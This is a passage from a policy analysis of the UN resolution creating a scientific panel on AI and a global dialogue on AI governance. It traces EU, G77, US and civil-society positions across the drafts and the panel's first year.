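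Rev2 also provided for one meeting a year at which the Panel would update the Assembly and hear its views, and rev3 and later drafts allowed up to two. These meetings are much less than the plenary the G77 had asked for, because the Assembly cannot approve or amend the Panel's reports at them.

The Panel's scientific task became narrower. In the zero draft, reproduced with comments by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), the Panel's assessments were to include analysis of gaps in capacity and biases in models. The CCIA wanted the Panel to build on existing research, and the adopted mandate is close to that request. The Panel is to produce one annual report, with thematic briefs if needed, that brings together and analyses existing research without prescribing policy. It therefore has no explicit power to commission the studies the G77 wanted.

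Rev3 added two smaller protections. UN employees cannot serve on the Panel, and voluntary contributions to the Panel and the Dialogue must be public. The disclosure rule is useful because states encouraged companies and others to give money.

### The Dialogue

The zero draft called the Dialogue an "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform", a phrase that both the EU and the G77 could cite in support of their positions. ARTICLE 19 and the other signatories objected to combining the two terms because they feared governments would use the Dialogue to negotiate AI rules among themselves. From rev1 on, the co-facilitators returned to the Compact's wording, which suited the EU better.

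The adopted format consists of a multistakeholder plenary with a high-level segment for governments, a presentation of the Panel's report, and thematic discussions. It has no separate government track, so on this point the EU got more of what it wanted than the G77 did.

Global Partners Digital thought rev2, which introduced this format, had reduced non-governmental participation to a single plenary segment. Rev1 had described the thematic discussions as multistakeholder, but rev2 used that word for the plenary instead. This reading seems too pessimistic, because the clause on involving all stakeholders covers the whole Dialogue. But the change does make it easier for an organiser to restrict a thematic session to governments.

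Iran read the text even more narrowly. Its representative told the Assembly that other participants' role must stay "supportive, complementary, and strictly confined to their respective mandate", and that the paragraphs on the Dialogue must follow the Assembly's rules and the prerogatives of states. These remarks show that the text did not settle the argument over what "multistakeholder" means, although they do not change the resolution.

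States agreed to hold the Dialogue once a year for up to two days, alongside existing UN meetings and alternating between Geneva and New York. The first session would be held in Geneva in 2026 alongside AI for Good, the International Telecommunication Union's AI summit, and the second in New York in 2027 alongside a UN forum on science and technology. This partly addressed the EU's April 2024 complaint about new bodies duplicating old ones. The G77, which had opposed combining existing meetings into the Dialogue, got a separate meeting, though one attached to another event.

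Civil society groups had asked for the meetings to be held in Geneva because activists from developing countries faced risks in travelling to New York. They got this for the first session, but not for the launch in September 2025 or the second session.

### Human rights

The human rights wording hardly changed after rev2. The Dialogue's listed topics include the respect, protection and promotion of human rights, along with safety, skills and computing power, and open-source software. Another topic covers transparency, accountability and human oversight in line with international law.

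That is modest compared with the human rights-based approach the EU had sought in the Compact. The Panel's mandate does not mention human rights, although the experts may study AI's effects on them as part of its "risks and impacts". In April, ARTICLE 19 and its co-signatories asked for both bodies to be based on human rights law and for OHCHR to have a defined role. The adopted text does not give OHCHR a defined role, but it provides for support from across the UN system, including a working group of UN agencies on AI. OHCHR can therefore contribute, but there is no guarantee that it will be asked to.

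Denmark's speech did not list stronger human rights language among the EU's priorities. Perhaps EU diplomats thought a resolution about how two bodies should work was a poor place to seek it, or perhaps they tried in private and failed. The public documents are consistent with either explanation.

### What the Dialogue should produce

The disagreement over the Dialogue's outcome lasted until the end of the negotiations. Under the zero draft, the Dialogue's co-chairs would only write a summary. Under rev1, whenever the Dialogue met in New York, they would also prepare a declaration on AI governance for the Assembly to adopt. Rev2 reduced this to a "substantive chapter" on AI in the Compact's review, due in the Assembly session that begins in September 2027. Under rev3, new co-facilitators would consult states on a separate resolution before the review. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft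 UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) listed this task among the main changes.

In rev4 the planned text was again a declaration. Only states would negotiate it, and companies, civil society and others could then endorse it. Civil society groups had criticised a very similar arrangement in the Compact.

Under the adopted paragraph 8, the co-chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will hold intergovernmental consultations "to agree on common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. They must take into account the summaries of earlier Dialogues and contributions from other stakeholders. The results will feed into the Compact's review.

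This wording is softer than rev3 or rev4, since it provides for neither a resolution nor a declaration, and "consultations" is weaker than rev4's "negotiations". But states will still be the ones who agree on the understandings. The United States objected even to this version, and its representative said that agreed understandings were unnecessary and did not fit with keeping the Dialogue a place for frank discussion. Global Partners Digital had also warned against outcomes negotiated purely by states, although it otherwise shared little of the Trump administration's position on global governance.

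The G77's argument for a firmer outcome is understandable. A small developing country has few diplomats, and a yearly exchange of views may not be worth their time if nothing follows from it.

### Why military AI is excluded

The resolution does not cover military AI. The co-facilitators added this limit gradually over several drafts. Rev2 used the phrase "in the non-military domain" only when describing commitments in the Compact. Rev3, according to the United Nations, applied the limit to the resolution itself, and the rev4 text published by the United Nations also applied it to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue. The final version kept both provisions.

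When the resolution was adopted, Russia's representative stressed the exclusion and argued that other forums already deal with the subject, especially the group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons in Geneva. The EU also uses other forums. According to the EEAS, its diplomats discussed AI and autonomous weapons at an informal meeting of Security Council members in April 2025.

Global Partners Digital worried about dual-use systems, which have both civilian and military uses. For example, police and armies can use the same facial recognition software. Read literally, the clause still allows the Panel to assess civilian uses of such a system, but a government that wants to avoid scrutiny could argue that the whole system is military.

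### The last month and the adoption

On 17 July the co-facilitators put rev4 under silence procedure until 13.00 the next day, according to a letter from Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025). They called it the "final draft", but *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025), a copied list of UN documents, includes a rev5 dated 1 August. At least one state had probably objected, though no public source appears to name it.

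The changes after rev4 look like a trade. Supporters of a stronger role for governments gained the clause on member states' nominations, while opponents of a negotiated declaration got the weaker consultations. This is a guess based on the wording, and the bargaining may have been more complicated.

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. Argentina dissociated itself from the whole text, as it had from the Compact. The United States joined the consensus but dissociated itself from the references to gender and to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030.

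Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, called the resolution balanced and said the group had shown "considerable flexibility". According to the G77, Iraq also warned other states not to mistake this for a willingness to give up core priorities. These were help for developing countries in building AI skills and infrastructure, participation in nominations, a clear outcome for the Dialogue, and the continuation of both bodies within a strong intergovernmental framework. Iran, a member of the group, said the text had "largely disregarded" these priorities, including the plenary, fellowships for developing countries, and a negotiated outcome every two years.

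Denmark spoke for the EU, and ten other countries aligned themselves with the statement. The Danish representative said that the process had been "tougher than expected" and that the EU was "not entirely satisfied with the final text" but was pleased to join the consensus. The representative did not explain either complaint, and the United Nations press summary left out both.

### What might have displeased the EU

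The clause on member states' nominations is the most likely cause. It bears directly on the first of the EU's two priorities, and after being absent from rev4 it came back in a form that favoured governments more than before. The British remarks about country slots suggest at least one other Western government was uneasy about political influence over the choice of experts.

The planned consultations on common understandings are also a plausible cause, because they let states alone decide the outcome of a process the EU wanted to be multistakeholder. But the final wording was milder than in rev3 or rev4, so if this was the EU's main complaint, it had already been partly addressed. The EU may also have been divided on the point, or content with an agreed outcome as long as others could contribute to it. Public sources do not establish whether the consultations were a cause.

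The cap of two experts per nationality restricts EU countries far less than it restricts the United States or China, because the EU's 27 nationalities could in theory supply 54 experts for a Panel of 40. The requirement of geographical balance is a much tighter limit on Europeans.

The military exclusion probably wasn't the problem either. The EU's AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, and neither of the priorities Denmark named concerned military systems.

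Cost is harder to rule out as a reason for the EU's dissatisfaction. EU diplomats had asked in 2024 who would pay for new bodies, and the resolution provided for funding from existing UN resources and voluntary contributions. Just before the adoption, the UN Secretariat estimated some of the costs at between $60,000 and $100,000 a year from 2026, excluding travel, but it could not yet estimate the cost of many of the meetings. Britain publicly regretted the uncertainty. Denmark did not mention it, which makes cost a less likely explanation, though EU members would pay a good share of any increase.

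## The Panel and the Dialogue in their first year

The UN launched the Dialogue at a meeting in New York on 25 September 2025, a month after the Assembly created it. The EU's speech, given by Latvian foreign minister Braže, was mostly a welcome, but it also included two requests about the Panel. According to the Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement on behalf of the European Union and its Member States* (2025), she wanted its members to come from legal, ethical, social, cultural and economic fields as well as AI research, and UN agencies to help the Secretary-General choose them.

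In *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), the London think tank Chatham House expected the new bodies to struggle with too little money, rivalry between the United States and China, and no means of enforcement.

### The vote on the 40 experts

The Secretary-General recommended 40 people from more than 2,600 candidates, after a review by three UN bodies, according to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*. The Assembly appointed them on 12 February 2026 to three-year terms. The United States asked for a recorded vote, in which 117 countries voted in favour, the United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*.

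No EU country voted against or abstained, and the Associated Press reported that America's allies in Europe voted in favour. However, the UN press release does not list the 117 countries that voted in favour, and 72 of the Assembly's 193 members did not take part in the vote, so one or more EU governments may have been absent.

The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She said the UN should focus on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid instead of trying to regulate technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. According to the Associated Press, she also said that the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and that the selection of experts was not transparent. Less than six months earlier, the United States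 had joined the consensus on the resolution that created both bodies, though with reservations.

The charge of overreach against the Panel is weak, since the Panel cannot prescribe policy. The complaint about the selection is stronger. The Assembly voted on the 40 names as a whole, so a government that objected to one expert could only withhold its support from all of them. Ukraine's representative supported the Panel but abstained because he saw a possible conflict of interest in the links between the expert nominated by Russia and a state-owned bank. In practice, the Assembly treated the list much like the "closed list" of rev2.

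Cyprus, which held the Council presidency, spoke for the EU after the vote and called on the 40 members to uphold the Panel's independence. Fifteen other countries joined the statement, including Australia, Canada, South Korea and Ukraine, although Ukraine had abstained. Britain asked the Panel to agree and publish rules on how it writes reports, uses evidence and manages disagreement.

### Requests for the Dialogue

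By April 2026 the Dialogue's co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, had proposed a programme with four themes. In a speech in New York on 8 April, published by the EEAS, EU diplomats welcomed the overall structure but said that plenary meetings took up more than one of the two days. They wanted more of that time for multistakeholder sessions. They also objected to duplicate sessions on the first day about making different countries' AI rules work together.

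The EU wanted a stronger title for the fourth theme. The co-chairs' draft, quoted in IISD's *UN Calls for Inputs to Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, was "Respecting, protecting, and promoting human rights: Transparency, accountability, and human oversight". The EU's version began with "Respect for human rights" and continued with a "responsible, accountable, transparent and human-centric approach to the lifecycle of AI".

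It is hard to see why this was stronger, since the EU's title left out the duty to protect. In human rights law, the duty to respect means that a state must not violate rights itself, while the duty to protect means that it must stop others from doing so. The duty to protect matters a great deal here because companies build most AI systems.

The most ambitious request was for a mechanism to track how governments carry out agreed principles, so that human rights commitments would "translate into measurable accountability at national level". But the 2026 session was due to produce only a summary by the co-chairs, so there would be few commitments to track.

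EU diplomats in Geneva repeated this request at a meeting organised by Switzerland and the International Telecommunication Union, according to the EEAS's *Consultation on the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Their statement was mostly the same as the one in New York, but left out the detailed comments on the programme because, they said, the EU had already made them there. In both cities they promised a written submission by the end of April, the UN's deadline. The EU gave a much more detailed speech in New York on 14 May.

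### Should human rights have their own theme?

In the May speech, the EEAS's *EU Statement -- Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Barbotte expressed "reservations" about putting human rights on the same footing as transparency, accountability and human oversight. She argued that human rights involve binding obligations under international law and cover everyone affected by an AI system, from its design to its use, while the other three are mainly procedural and technical safeguards meant to help enforce those obligations.

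The distinction between human rights and transparency is sound, within limits. A government could publish every detail of a mass surveillance system and put an official in charge of each decision, and the system could still violate the right to privacy. If states discuss the two subjects together, they may spend the time on disclosure rules and avoid asking whether some systems should exist. The 2025 resolution also supports the EU's position, because it lists human rights and transparency as separate topics.

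Law and procedure overlap more than the speech suggests, though. The right to an effective remedy is itself a human right, and it depends on people being able to find out how an authority reached a decision. Safeguards can also be binding law, as in the EU's AI Act, which requires transparency and human oversight for high-risk systems. Human rights obligations also differ between states. The United States has not ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, and China has not ratified the one on civil and political rights.

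The EU's position also shifted between April and May, since its proposed title had combined human rights with accountability and transparency. In the same May speech, Barbotte called transparency, accountability and oversight a precondition for testing whether AI systems comply with human rights. That is a reason to discuss these topics together with human rights, provided that human rights come first.

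Other parts of the speech went further than the EU's earlier requests. Barbotte advocated "a baseline of shared binding principles and guardrails, notably international human rights law". This was probably not a call for a treaty, though it sounds like one, because the main example is law that already exists. The Dialogue could not have adopted a treaty anyway. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* explains that it is a discussion forum without binding outputs.

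The call for independent audits was more practical. Barbotte said that trust in AI "cannot rest on self-assessment or voluntary disclosure alone", and that outsiders must be able to check systems throughout their life. She suggested that the Dialogue work towards shared audit methods, certification and ways of evaluating high-risk systems. This may have been the EU's most useful proposal, because countries with very different laws could use the same audit methods.

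She also asked for explicit attention to agentic AI, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. She said existing frameworks, presumably including the AI Act, do not yet adequately address accountability for such systems or control over them.

The speech had more to offer developing countries than the EU's 2024 statements on the Compact, though it included no new money. It covered who controls data and computing power, and support for countries that want to build their own AI infrastructure. Barbotte invited contributions based on the African Union's AI strategy and the work of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc.

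### Questions for the Panel

The Panel's co-chairs, the journalist Maria Ressa and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, briefed the Assembly on 19 June. Barbotte asked them how the Panel manages conflicts of interest, given that many members have ties to large technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes. According to the EEAS, she said safeguards should prevent those organisations from taking part in the Panel's internal deliberations or having access to them. This went beyond the disclosure of interests that the 2025 resolution requires.

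Bengio had already explained that seven working groups wrote drafts on subjects from the economy to human rights, and that every member could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). A smaller editorial group, also open to all members, handled urgent decisions. This openness may reduce the influence of any one member, but it also gives each of the 40 members access to every group's work, which makes the EU's question about their employers more important. Neither co-chair explained in the opening briefing how the Panel handles conflicts of interest.

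The EU also asked how the Panel settles scientific disagreements and how its report would show them. Ressa had partly answered this when she said that when 40 scientists must agree, "you build toward the center", and that governments should read the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Her remarks suggest that readers would see what the members agreed on but might not learn how much stronger some members' concerns were.

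Finally, the EU proposed topics for the Panel's thematic briefs:

- recent developments in AI;
- the environment;
- human rights due diligence, meaning checks by companies and others for harm to people's rights;
- education;
- the labour market;
- children;
- cybersecurity;
- malicious use by non-state groups;
- AI's contribution to development and well-being.

The list is long for a Panel whose members were already attending two or three meetings a week. Bengio also asked governments to keep funding in-person meetings. He considered the April meeting in Madrid essential to the report. Chatham House had predicted that money would be among the problems.

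### Two days in Geneva

The first session took place on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* puts total attendance at more than 3,000, including over 60 ministers, while the EEAS puts it at more than 4,200.

Viola's speech for the EU, published as the EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), emphasised innovation, describing European investment in supercomputers and data centres and an "AI-first approach" to industry. He then turned to risks, including harm to children, attacks on power grids, the energy and water that AI consumes, and the use of creative work without adequate payment. He linked innovation and risk through trust, arguing that people will not adopt AI without trust and that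 there will be no innovation without adoption.

The Panel presented its preliminary report the same day and warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). Viola said the findings had "already made an important contribution" but did not discuss them, focusing instead on the Panel's role. He said governments were making decisions, or failing to make them, on the basis of projections, advocacy and competitive pressure, and that the Panel could give them a factual baseline if it was free from outside influence.

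He restated the EU's commitment to international human rights law and multistakeholder participation. But he did not repeat the requests for a follow-up mechanism, binding principles or independent audits, and he did not mention agentic AI. A short speech to ministers cannot cover every detail, but governments that heard only the July speech would not have known that the EU had made these requests.

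Potzel, the EU ambassador in Geneva, attended with Viola and represented the Delegation for the rest of the week, which included the AI for Good summit and the WSIS Forum. The United States also took part, despite its vote in February. According to the G20 Interfaith Forum's blog from the meeting, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*, US representative Katy Strickland argued that governments should treat industry as a full partner because companies often understand AI's development better.

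The co-chairs published an 18-page summary on 8 September. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the summary's four areas of "emerging convergence": AI's promise and its wider effects, the divides between countries, human rights, and international cooperation. The table compares the EU's requests with these four areas and with the programme given in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

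| EU request | Result |
|---|---|
| Less plenary time | Over five hours of plenary, including the opening and the Panel's presentation, before the first thematic session |
| No duplicate sessions on interoperable rules | Two plenaries with the same title on the first day, two hours for governments and one for a multistakeholder segment |
| A new title for the human rights theme, and separation from safeguards | Draft title kept, with both subjects together |
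| A mechanism to track commitments | Not in the areas of convergence |
| Binding principles and shared audit methods | Not in the areas of convergence |
| Attention to children's safety | Singled out in the area on human rights |
| A summary that includes disagreements | Mentions differing views on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms" of governance |

The co-chairs had changed the titles of other themes after the first draft, so they could have changed the one on human rights. According to the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the co-chairs designed the themes carefully to keep all member states on board. Some governments may therefore have resisted a separate human rights theme, although this is a guess.

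The EU could be fairly satisfied with the summary's recognition of multistakeholder engagement and of the need for coherence among existing initiatives. The language on human rights is weaker, because saying that rights "must be considered" throughout the life of an AI system falls well short of making them the standard for it. The co-chairs wrote the summary themselves, so even its stronger passages do not commit governments.

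### The case for states and development first

In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five civil society coalitions said that discussions of human rights were uneven across the themes, that people outside government had few chances to engage directly with governments, and that women and Indigenous Peoples were insufficiently represented. The first complaint complicates the EU's argument about themes, because a separate session on human rights could make it easier for participants to ignore the subject in the other three.

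The coalitions wanted much more than the EU did. They called for mandatory human rights assessments, and for bans or moratoria on uses such as biometric mass surveillance and harmful social scoring. In May the EU had called AI-enabled surveillance an acute risk to free expression and assembly, but it had not asked the Dialogue to support a ban. Both wanted OHCHR involved, and the coalitions also wanted proper funding for its advisory service.

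*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), by three international lawyers, compares the speeches. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all referred to human rights law, but the statements of Japan, Türkiye, and the G77 and China made no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom. The article concludes that a global human rights-based approach divides countries and cannot serve as the common ground a dialogue needs, but that access to AI technology could.

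This evidence is suggestive, but one speech is a small sample. Uruguay had spoken for the G77 in February and June, and it mentioned human rights when it spoke for itself. The group's silence may therefore reflect what more than 130 governments can agree to say rather than what each of them thinks. Japan's silence also shows that the division is not simply between rich and poor countries.

On the opposing side, many of the countries behind the Dialogue value it for its legitimacy, because the UN is the only place where every country can take part in shaping global rules, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*. A government without computing power, trained staff or reliable internet has little to regulate and may see European AI rules as a luxury. At the June briefing, the G77 asked the Panel about affordable access, financing and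 technology transfer. The Arab Group wanted consensus among states, a sovereign right to set national AI policy, and respect for human rights that takes account of each state's "cultural specificities", according to UN Transcripts.

This is persuasive as a prediction of what 193 governments can agree on, but it is a weaker argument for leaving human rights until later. Governments can use imported AI for surveillance as easily as for health care, and most of them have already accepted legal obligations on privacy and free expression. The EU also has reason to fear wording like the Arab Group's qualification, because a government could use it to justify almost any restriction. The EU accepted part of the development case in May, when Barbotte called capacity-building a "cornerstone" of governance, but it has not yet said how much it would pay for capacity-building.

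### Preparations for New York

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed its co-chairs, Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, according to the United Nations. For the first time since the Compact talks began, neither of the two ambassadors in charge comes from an EU country. Sweden, Spain and Estonia had each held one of the posts. But South Korea joined the EU's statement on the Panel in February, so the EU may find one of the co-chairs sympathetic to its views on independence.

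Williams and Cha have a harder task than their predecessors because they must also run the consultations on "common understandings" before the Compact's review in September 2027. Joris de Mooij argued in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (NYU Center on International Cooperation, 2026) that universal membership gives the Dialogue its legitimacy but also makes it hard for members to agree on anything beyond the lowest common denominator. He expected the months between the two sessions to determine whether they can.

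In its May speech, the EU had proposed regular consultations during those months, open to governments and everyone else, and informal groups in which participants from each thematic session could continue their work. Civil society groups asked the new co-chairs to attend the IGF, which falls between the two Dialogues. Either step would give outsiders a chance to influence the common understandings before states negotiate them, but no say in the final wording.

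The Panel has begun to publish thematic briefs, as the EU had hoped, although Bengio had announced them before Barbotte spoke in June. Its first full annual report is due in time for the New York meeting.
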